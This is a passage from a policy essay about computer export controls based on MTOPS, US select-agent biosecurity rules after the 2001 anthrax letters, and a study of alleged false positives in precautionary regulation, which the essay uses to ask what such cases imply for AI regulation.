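| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
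| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-chip computers of 26,000 expected |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Intel Itanium server chip: 6,500 |

The export limit on computer speed was roughly 30 times the speed of a single common chip in 1992 and again in 2002. In between, the government let the limit fall so far behind chip speeds that in late 1999 a single chip could exceed the limit for military buyers.

### The Power Mac G4

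Apple's Power Mac G4 went on sale in the autumn of 1999. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* quotes Steve Jobs boasting at the launch that the government had classified it as a supercomputer and banned its export to over 50 countries. A television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer and called Pentium PCs harmless.

The 400 MHz G4 rated 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). But Jobs was exaggerating, because the regulations had dropped the word "supercomputer" in 1996 and the G4 was never on the munitions list. Civilian buyers in tier 3 did not need a licence for it, but a 1997 law required the seller to notify the government of each tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS and give officials ten days to object. This was hardly practical for a mass-market computer. Apple could not market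 the G4 in those countries until January, according to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). Competing PCs were close behind. A 733 MHz Pentium III rated 1,710 MTOPS, and AMD's 700 MHz Athlon exceeded the limit at 2,130.

Most of the G4's rating came from its speed on 32-bit numbers, which are useful for graphics and sound. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* cites a peak of 3.2 billion operations a second, which the chip reached on these numbers. Counted at two thirds each, those operations come to about 2,130 MTOPS. The chip was much slower on the 64-bit numbers that weapons simulations typically need.

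Officials already knew the limit was out of date. The White House had announced on 1 July 1999 that it would raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit to 6,500, but the 1997 law gave Congress six months to review any change to the notification level. The new limit took effect on 23 January 2000.

### Joining permitted machines together

Raising the speed limit could not solve the problem of clusters, in which many ordinary computers share one task over a network. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence limit was 28,000. One of the clusters it pictured was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The software was free or widely sold, and scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that linking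 the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

Clustering also made the rating unreliable. The ratings of about 40 Pentium III computers add up to 70,000 MTOPS. But the processors in a cluster spend time distributing work and exchanging results, and MTOPS did not measure how quickly they could do so. Two systems with the same rating could therefore differ greatly in what they could calculate. Government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid.

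Clusters did not replace every large computer. Livermore found that they performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. They took more labour to run, and some problems could not be divided among many processors working at once. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single high-performance computer. GAO argued in 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective, but in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) it objected that a higher limit would give countries machines they had struggled to build for themselves. Both points can be true if the controls had lost much of their effect but not all of it.

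### Raising the limit without studying the risk

The 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in the speed limit to Congress. The justification had to cover the foreign availability of the newly permitted computers, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed increases in 1999, 2000, 2001, 2002 and 2006 and found the justification inadequate every time.

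In August 2000, the president's report mentioned 22 military applications, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The 2002 increase in the limit, to 190,000 MTOPS, was based on a forecast that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Itanium chips, which would approach that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The forecast had come from the industry that wanted the increase, and Commerce had not checked it independently. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

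The Defense Department replied in GAO's 2006 review that analysing every application was impractical because there were too many and computers changed too fast. It added that military work ran on everything from desktop workstations to the largest machines. That is a fair objection to the list Congress demanded. According to the study of the 172 applications, a program did not necessarily need a computer as fast as the one it ran on.

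But officials also failed to do a more useful analysis of what China or Russia could do with the newly permitted machines that they could not do already. The outside researchers had asked the intelligence agencies a similar question and received few answers. Without that information, the government did not know what it was giving up by raising the limit or what it had gained by keeping one.

### Sales lost and licences delayed

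There is little evidence that foreign competitors took the business that the controls denied to American firms, as industry had warned they would. In 1998 American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3, and GAO concluded that foreign suppliers had not affected American exporters' sales. After the 2002 increase, American firms could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to tier 3 without a licence, while the common limit in the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, was still 28,000.

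Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to tier 3 countries, nearly half of them for China, and only 141 needed a licence. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the value of all applications to sell computer equipment, technology and software to China in the 2004 financial year at $35 million, less than 0.2 percent of American computer exports worldwide. That figure leaves out customers who never applied.

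The complaint about delay was more credible. The Computer & Communication Industry Association (2000), a trade group, called the system "badly broken" and wanted Congress to shorten or abolish the 180-day wait for changes to tier 3 limits. Six months is a long time in a market where a new chip can double the speed of the last one. The wait also made officials process notices for machines that were about to become ordinary. In January 2002 they still had to inspect about 700 exported computers in China, some of which were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

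### Time and information

Supporters of the rule could argue that it slowed rivals even if it did not stop them. The Defense Department conceded in 2006 that export controls could not prevent military computing and could only limit access to the most efficient and reliable machines. That aim was reasonable, since a laboratory that had to build and run its own cluster would have to divert time and staff to it. It is unknown how long the controls delayed rivals. McLoughlin and Fergusson suggest that the poor state of Soviet technology, discovered after 1989, showed the effect of CoCom, but central planning would have held back Soviet computing anyway.

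The 1996 rule was also meant to reveal how other countries used fast computers for military purposes, by tracking global sales. Exporters had to record each buyer, the intended use and the machine's speed, a task the government estimated would take two minutes per sale. GAO found in 1998 that the records reaching the government were incomplete, and exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military. Inspections could have filled some of the gaps, but the Chinese government dictated their timing. Officials learned roughly how many machines went to each country, but much less about how people used them.

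GAO's experts had also discussed fitting exported computers with devices that would report back to the United States. They doubted this would work, because an owner could tamper with the device and because the device could not show what the computer was calculating.

### A new measure in 2006

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overstated the scientific power of cheap chips by up to a factor of two, because it counted operations on short words. The new formula ignores those operations. It multiplies each processor's peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight and adds up the results.

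The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised hardware that performs the same operation on a row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. With the limit at 0.75, an exporter needed a licence for a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion operations a second and for an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion. The government concentrated on specialised machines that buyers could not assemble from common parts and largely stopped trying to control the rest. By then, 360 of the world's 500 fastest listed computers were clusters. Of 29 computers that had needed a licence for tier 3 since the 2002 increase, 28 no longer did.

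### The power to change the number

The rule survived so long because officials could revise it. Commerce set the limits in regulations rather than statute, and expected from the start to review them every 18 to 24 months. In 1999 the White House shortened the interval to six months. The president could raise the licensing limit for civilian buyers immediately, and did so in July 1999, but the limit that the G4 later exceeded could not change until January 2000.

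The limits were hardest to revise where Congress had intervened. In August 2000 the licence limit rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, but exporters had to keep reporting sales above 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Congress had also written MTOPS into the 1997 law. President Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, and the Commerce Department argued in 2002 that only new legislation could remove MTOPS, but the House rejected repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The government therefore kept using MTOPS for more than five years after its own experts had called it invalid.

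Raising the MTOPS limit kept most ordinary computers outside the rule, though it did not make MTOPS a good measure of danger. New desktops in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the limits of January 1996, all of them would have needed a licence for export to a military buyer in China, and many would have needed one for export to any Chinese buyer.

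## Biosecurity rules after the 2001 anthrax letters

The main biosecurity rules in the United States control who may possess, use or transfer the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list, known as select agents. Congress ordered the list in 1996, but the rules were light until the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The government tightened the rules after the letters had killed people, so it was responding to a real danger. People have since disagreed about how much worse an attack could be and whether rules for laboratories would prevent one.

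### Aum Shinrikyo, Larry Wayne Harris and the anthrax letters

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo spent four years trying to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, reports that the group never obtained virulent strains and apparently could not work successfully with the strains it had. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway instead, killing more than a dozen people.

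Two months later Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a laboratory supplier. No law stopped a private person from buying them. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), Harris faxed the supplier a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory. Staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about slow delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

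*Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) records 22 cases of anthrax and 5 deaths from the 2001 letters. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite an estimate that the attacks caused more than $1 billion in direct economic damage. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for about 30 years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a researcher in the US biodefence programme carried out the deadliest biological attack in American history.

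### Forecasts of a larger attack

In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, called the biological threat the greatest existential danger in the world and predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within ten years. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

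The WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) gives four reasons for this forecast: terrorists were seeking such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, al-Qaeda had the reach and organisation to use them, and the necessary materials and technology were spreading. These reasons justify concern, but they do not show that the probability was above 50 percent.

The forecast was also vague about the size of the attack. Graham's Senate testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, included chemical and radiological weapons in the forecast. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski criticised the prediction because the government estimate behind it covered anything from a nuclear explosion to a letter bomb that killed one person. Yet by January 2010 Graham and Talent were warning of an attack that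 would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies".

No attack like that happened by the end of 2013. In April of that year, a Mississippi man posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Barack Obama and a senator, but they hurt nobody. Those letters may have fulfilled the forecast if it is read literally. The forecast gave only the chance that any such weapon would be used at all, but a government deciding how much to spend on biodefence needed to know the chance of thousands of deaths.

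### Leitenberg and his critics

Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in 2005 that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. He reasoned that an attack is hard to carry out because a group has to obtain the right strain, handle it safely, grow it, store it and then spread it in a form that infects people. Al-Qaeda had recruited a trained microbiologist, but it had apparently not begun laboratory work when American forces reached Afghanistan in 2001.

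Official warnings tended to skip these steps. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, had written that a kilogram of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. Leitenberg estimated that about 50 kilograms would kill between 0 and 95,000 people, depending on the preparation, weather and means of release. Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. Assumptions like that made it almost impossible for the players to contain the outbreak.

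Leitenberg also thought the exaggeration did harm. He said American officials had aroused al-Qaeda's interest in bioterrorism by talking about how easy it was. And he objected that the NIH was to receive $1.76 billion for biodefence research in 2006 but would spend only $120 million on influenza, which kills tens of thousands of Americans in a typical year.

Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, made the main counterargument in testimony to Congress. He argued that because defences take years to build, what terrorists can do today matters less than what they will be able to do as biotechnology spreads, a concern that AI has since revived. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" could mean much longer than several years. Alan Pearson, who reviewed an earlier Leitenberg book in "Bioweapons" for *Issues in Science and Technology*, agreed that a major attack was probably unlikely for some time. But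 he thought Leitenberg had said too little about advances in biology and had largely ignored how bad an attack might be.

No terrorist group is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack since then, so Leitenberg's view of the near-term risk has held up better than Frist's. Leitenberg was weaker on the anthrax letters, which he set aside because nobody yet knew who had sent them. The letters showed that a skilled person with access to a good laboratory could produce dangerous spores, even if al-Qaeda could not. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a survey of 59 specialists whose opinions differed widely, with biologists often rating an attack less likely than the others did.

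A break-even calculation shows why the size of the attack matters so much. Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), in *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, estimated that an anthrax cloud over a suburb would cost $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. Congress appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism in the four years after the letters, or about $7.5 billion a year. Suppose, for illustration, that this spending would halve the loss from an attack:

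| People exposed to anthrax | Loss | Loss averted | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $26.2 billion | $13.1 billion | 57 percent |
| 1 million | $262 billion | $131 billion | 5.7 percent |

The spending would not be worth its cost even if an attack as costly as the 2001 letters came every year. The calculation leaves out inflation since 1997 and any benefit against natural disease, both of which would lower the attack frequency needed to justify the spending. Still, two people who agreed on how often attacks would come could reach opposite conclusions about the budget if one expected only small attacks and the other expected a million people to be exposed.

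### The registration gap and the laws that closed it

The first select agent rules, in force from April 1997, were a response to the Harris case and dealt with transfers. A laboratory had to register with CDC if it sent or received any of 42 listed agents, but not if it only stored them. After the 2001 attacks, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories had anthrax, especially the Ames strain used in the letters. CDC could name only those that had shipped or received it since 1997, so the list was probably incomplete.

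The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes did not reasonably justify. It also barred "restricted persons" from any access to select agents. Restricted persons include fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and anyone ever committed to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism are also restricted unless they are permanent US residents.

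The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 closed the registration gap by covering possession and use as well as transfer. Anyone seeking access must have a legitimate reason and submit fingerprints for a background check, called a security risk assessment. The government can inspect laboratories and must review the list at least every two years. The law also extended the rules to pathogens of crops and livestock. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval.

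Registration alone is process regulation, but the 2002 law also required permission to do the work, which is substantive regulation. The registration requirement is the easiest part to defend because it corrected a specific failure that the investigation had exposed, and it would have been useful whether the risk of another attack was high or low.

### Papers per million dollars

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of the rules appeared in 2010. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. Morse reports their averages, from which the last two columns follow:

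| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before | Same, relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | – |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 in research funding before 2002 and about $333,000 afterwards. The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, from about $38,000 to $59,000, although the rules did not apply to it. Dividing each select agent's increase by the *Klebsiella* increase, to remove the rise common to both, gives a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. That range is lower than the "two- to fivefold" increase that the Carnegie Mellon group announced. The anthrax factor is also imprecise. A cost of $333,000 per paper is equivalent to 3 papers per million dollars, and if that 3 is rounded, the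 true factor could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.4.

Morse, a CDC scientist who had helped design the 1996 framework, objected that the remaining increase could not all be due to the rules. The comparison did not account for the kind of research being funded. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive, the price of laboratory animals had gone up, and universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants. The salary change should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, but a shift towards testing vaccines and drugs in animals would have raised costs mainly for select agents. The sudden growth in biodefence funding would have done the same, because new teams need equipment and training before they can publish. The rules probably made research more expensive, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the growth in funding.

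After the rules took effect, the number of papers published each year rose markedly, new researchers entered the field, and more institutions took part. A few gatekeeper institutions did not come to dominate, as Dias and colleagues had expected they would. More authors also left the field than before. Dias and colleagues did not find this change among *Klebsiella* researchers, though Morse suggested that some of those who left were graduate students moving on after their degrees. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

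Researchers complained mostly about delay and paperwork. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, who said she was cleared to work in a maximum-containment laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to start training in a less secure laboratory. Her group had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Some of these delays came from the army's own stricter rules and from foreign laws. In an earlier survey, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades.

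Even so, 93.4 percent of investigators in another survey thought the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the rules. The survey covered only people who had stayed in the field, so it missed anyone the rules had driven away, but its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists saw the whole system as pointless.

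### What the absence of thefts can show

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released select agents and no reports of theft. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in those years. Investigators confirmed one of the 88 reported losses, a fungus that disappeared during shipment, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

This record is weak evidence of whether the rules prevented theft, because nobody kept a comparable count before 2002, and thefts may have been just as rare then. An insider can also take a trace of bacteria and grow more, leaving the original vial in place. According to Casman, the rules nevertheless made researchers record the exact volumes they moved between containers. Such records work better for a substance that cannot multiply. If Ivins sent the letters, he used material from his own laboratory,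 and no theft report would have revealed it.

Many select agents also occur in nature. Someone with microbiological training could isolate anthrax from soil or an infected animal, and the rules would then serve mainly to prosecute that person. But Morse cites a review of known cases in which more than half of the criminals and terrorists who obtained biological agents had bought them from legitimate suppliers or stolen them. The rules make both harder. They give the most protection against smallpox, which no longer exists in nature.

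### Thomas Butler and the destroyed collections

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing, which set off a bioterrorism scare. He then signed a confession that he had already destroyed them, but later said he had signed it under duress. Brickley notes in *Of Cuffs and Custodians* that the first indictment contained no terrorism charge and did not accuse Butler of breaking the new select agent rules.

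Prosecutors brought 69 charges against Butler. The Scientist's *Thomas Butler convicted* reports that the jury acquitted him of smuggling plague samples and of lying to the FBI about them. It found him guilty on 47 counts, but 44 concerned contracts, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005). Most involved drug company payments that the university said it should have received. The plague-related convictions concerned a mislabelled package he had sent to Tanzania without an export permit. *Butler Gambles on Appeal* (Malakoff, 2004) reports that the judge cut seven years off a possible nine-year term.

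The case was therefore not strictly a cost of the select agent rules, since Butler could have faced the same charges without them. But it showed researchers what could happen after they reported a problem. In another early case, prosecutors charged a Connecticut graduate student who had kept anthrax-infected tissue from an old laboratory freezer. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that prominent biologists openly feared the new penalties. Many respondents to the survey that showed 93 percent support for regulation also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Such fear can make a safety rule less effective, because the government depends on scientists to report missing samples.

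Some laboratories destroyed their samples. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed colleagues and documented 13 such cases, involving viruses, bacteria and fungi, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Imperiale said the true number might be higher. Old collections can be valuable in unexpected ways, as when stored influenza viruses helped scientists understand the 2009 pandemic strain. The CDC tried to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and Morse notes that laboratories were already losing collections for lack of money before the rules existed. The 13 cases show that samples were lost, but not how much the losses harmed research.

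### The smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003

The government made a larger and more measurable error with smallpox. The disease had killed nobody since 1978, and the only declared stocks of the virus were in one American and one Russian laboratory. Officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have obtained the virus. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the military would vaccinate about half a million troops and that civilian health workers could volunteer for the vaccine. The government planned to vaccinate up to 500,000 of these workers quickly and then offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers.

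Civilian smallpox vaccinations began on 24 January 2003. By the end of October, 37,901 people had volunteered, less than 8 percent of the first target. Many hospitals declined to take part. Health workers doubted that an attack was likely, and until April there was no federal fund to compensate people injured by the vaccine. The armed forces, which could order their members to be vaccinated, had vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May.

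CDC received 822 reports of health problems among the civilian volunteers after vaccination. It classed 100 as serious, including 85 hospital admissions, two permanent disabilities and three deaths. The vaccine did not necessarily cause all of these problems. But doctors found 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining, about one for every 1,800 people vaccinated, which they had not expected from experience in the 1960s. In March CDC told people with known heart disease not to have the vaccine.

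American forces found no smallpox in Iraq. Leitenberg reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies did not believe the virus had passed from the Soviet Union or Russia to any other state. Officials did not know this for certain in 2002, and vaccinating some health workers in advance was reasonable because they would have been the first people exposed. In a model published in January 2003, Samuel Bozzette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation favoured vaccinating health workers in advance unless the chance of any attack was very low. The target of 10 million needed a much better justification than the government offered. The government also never published an estimate of the probability of an attack, which would have let volunteers weigh the risk for themselves.

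The campaign was still better designed than the swine flu programme of 1976. Vaccination was voluntary for civilians and began with a small group, so the heart problems came to light before millions had been vaccinated. The government also stockpiled enough vaccine for the whole population, the option its predecessors had rejected in 1976. One of the safer smallpox vaccines funded later, Jynneos, became the main American vaccine against mpox, a related disease, during the 2022 outbreak.

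### Germany's public health approach

Germany had many anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but did not write new biosecurity laws in response. Morse, drawing on work by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, explains that the United States treated bioterrorism as a security problem and restricted a list of possible weapons, while Germany treated it as part of the problem of infectious disease. Germany already had laws on the safe handling of pathogens, the oldest from 1900. They required scientists to have certain qualifications and a state licence to work with dangerous germs.

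These laws covered more microbes than the American list, and anyone working with the most dangerous group needed the equivalent of a security clearance. Britain's approach was closer to the American one. A 2001 law tightened access to 82 pathogens and toxins and allowed the government to vet laboratory staff.

The comparison with Germany shows that a country could license scientists and vet those handling the most dangerous pathogens without creating a separate security system. It cannot show which system prevents more terrorism, because Germany has had no attack like the anthrax letters, either before 2001 or since. The United States had no general licensing law to build on, so its closest equivalent would have been registration and vetting at every high-containment laboratory. In 2008 the Graham–Talent commission recommended registering all such laboratories, because an unknown number with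 dangerous pathogens were outside the federal rules.

### Ranking agents by risk

Until 2012 the American rules applied the same controls to every select agent, although the agents differ greatly in how deadly they are and how easily someone could use them as weapons. The only exemptions were for weakened strains. For example, since 2003 laboratories have been free to work with the Sterne strain of anthrax, a livestock vaccine, because it lacks some of the genes that make the bacterium dangerous.

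In 2009 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk. In July 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents most likely to be deliberately misused and to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage. A federal panel picked 13, which became Tier 1. They include the agents that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, which seldom infects people but could devastate livestock farming. The final rule for human pathogens, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), appeared in the Federal Register after two rounds of public comment.

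Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must have three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and annual training on recognising colleagues who pose a threat. They must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. These measures were a response to the Ivins case. The background check introduced in 2002 mainly covers criminal records, terrorist links and other legal disqualifications, so a respected army scientist whose mental health was deteriorating could easily have passed it.

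Ranking the agents made the rules more proportionate by placing the strictest requirements on the agents that could do the most harm. The rules were still expensive to follow, and Berger and colleagues found that many institutions had limited the number of people in their select agent programmes and cut back on visiting scientists to save on personnel security. The two-yearly reviews have continued to add and remove agents. In 2021 the government added laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and covid-19, and in January 2025 it removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a common livestock disease.

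### From bird flu experiments to the order of May 2025

The select agent rules control who may have a pathogen but place few limits on what an approved scientist may do with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Experiments* describes two narrow categories of work that need special permission. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the review of these experiments "the one small bright spot" in otherwise almost unregulated pathogen research. Ebright thought the rules were too weak, while many of his colleagues found them too burdensome. Both could be right, because a laboratory might spend weeks on inventories and still need no outside approval for a dangerous experiment.

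That gap became a public issue in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the government began requiring reviews of federally funded "dual use research of concern", meaning work that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm, but the requirement covered only 15 agents.

Laboratory accidents then drew attention away from terrorists. In 2014 the CDC may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building near Washington. A year later the army discovered that staff at one of its laboratories had been shipping live anthrax for about a decade, thinking it was dead. All of this happened at approved institutions with vetted staff. The rules had concentrated on keeping out people who might cause harm deliberately, but the most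 frequent failures turned out to be mistakes by authorized staff.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a health department review, which examined only a handful of projects over the following years. After the covid-19 pandemic and the unresolved dispute over whether a laboratory accident started it, the Biden administration wrote a policy that covered many more agents and required a higher level of review for work that could create a pandemic pathogen.

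This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and suspended such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Its definition covers work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, if the result could have significant consequences for society. This is broad enough that it may cover routine studies of drug resistance. That summer, NIH halted dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

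The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025, and scientists were still waiting for the replacement at the start of 2026. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research also preceded any proof of danger, but it applied to specified experiments, and scientists reviewed it at Asilomar seven months later.

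## Whether past false alarms tell us anything about AI

Some critics of AI regulation point to a long record of false alarms. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include predictions of famine and overpopulation from the 1960s and 1970s. Lewis expects rules based on exaggerated fear to stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, has long called such episodes "technopanics". He wants governments to let new technologies develop and to deal with harms as they appear.

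In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this among his false alarms because covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is roughly the number of officially reported deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis allows. He also accepts that nuclear weapons posed a real existential risk, so at least one fear of this kind was justified. His argument therefore depends on how often such alarms are false, which few people have tried to measure.

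### The study of 88 alleged false positives

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors also invited industry to submit cases of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable examples emerged. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such cases by searching the literature on health and the environment for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives, most of them from a handful of publications.

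They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and then journal articles. A case qualified only if a regulator had acted and later science had confidently ruled out the risk. The 2013 update by Hansen and Tickner lists all 88 cases, which divide as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
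|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The definition was "too narrow" when critics considered only one of several hazards, such as nuclear accidents but not nuclear waste. Nitrites involve a trade-off because they can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning.

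The 1976 swine flu programme was one of the four confirmed false positives. Another was the cancer warning that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, after studies found bladder tumours in rats. Scientists now generally agree that saccharin does not cause these tumours in people. The third was the reluctance of the US Food and Drug Administration to let companies kill germs in food with radiation, which international reviews found safe for consumers. The fourth was in 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The disease came back but did far less damage.

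Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that under their criteria, even nonexistent risks could count as real. According to Cox, for example, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox also objected that they had called a risk real because a company had contaminated its own product, probably a reference to the benzene found in Perrier mineral water. If Cox is right, their method may partly explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner later conceded that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stood by the overall result.

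The test makes false positives hard to find, because a case usually failed to qualify when expert panels disagreed about the hazard, and scientists can rarely show that a harm is absent. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Even so, Cox's examples show mainly that some risks classed as real were uncertain. Reclassifying them would add more cases to the undecided group than to the false positives.

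The 88 cases are ones that somebody had complained about, not a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is also not the error rate of precautionary regulation. The study is better evidence about the complaints, many of which were careless. In 11 cases, for example, no regulator had acted.

### Applying the definition to population, encryption and biosecurity

Because the search covered only health and the environment, it missed population control and encryption. Of the policies described in earlier sections, only the swine flu programme was among the 88. The others would probably have come out like this:

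| Policy | Did later evidence rule out the feared harm? | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control in India and China | Yes for mass famine in the 1970s, less clearly for slower growth in incomes | False positive or undecided |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Largely, for the weakened bacteria used in most experiments | Close to a false positive |
| Encryption export controls | No, because criminals and foreign governments did use encryption | Real risk or trade-off |
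| Select agent rules | No, because the anthrax letters had already killed people | Real risk |
| Smallpox vaccination in 2003 | Largely, since American forces found no smallpox in Iraq | Close to a false positive |

The definition fits these cases badly because it depends only on whether the danger was real. Encryption controls would not count as a mistake, although they left ordinary users with weak security. Population control might count as one, but for the wrong reason, since forced sterilisation would have been indefensible even if Ehrlich's forecast had been sound.

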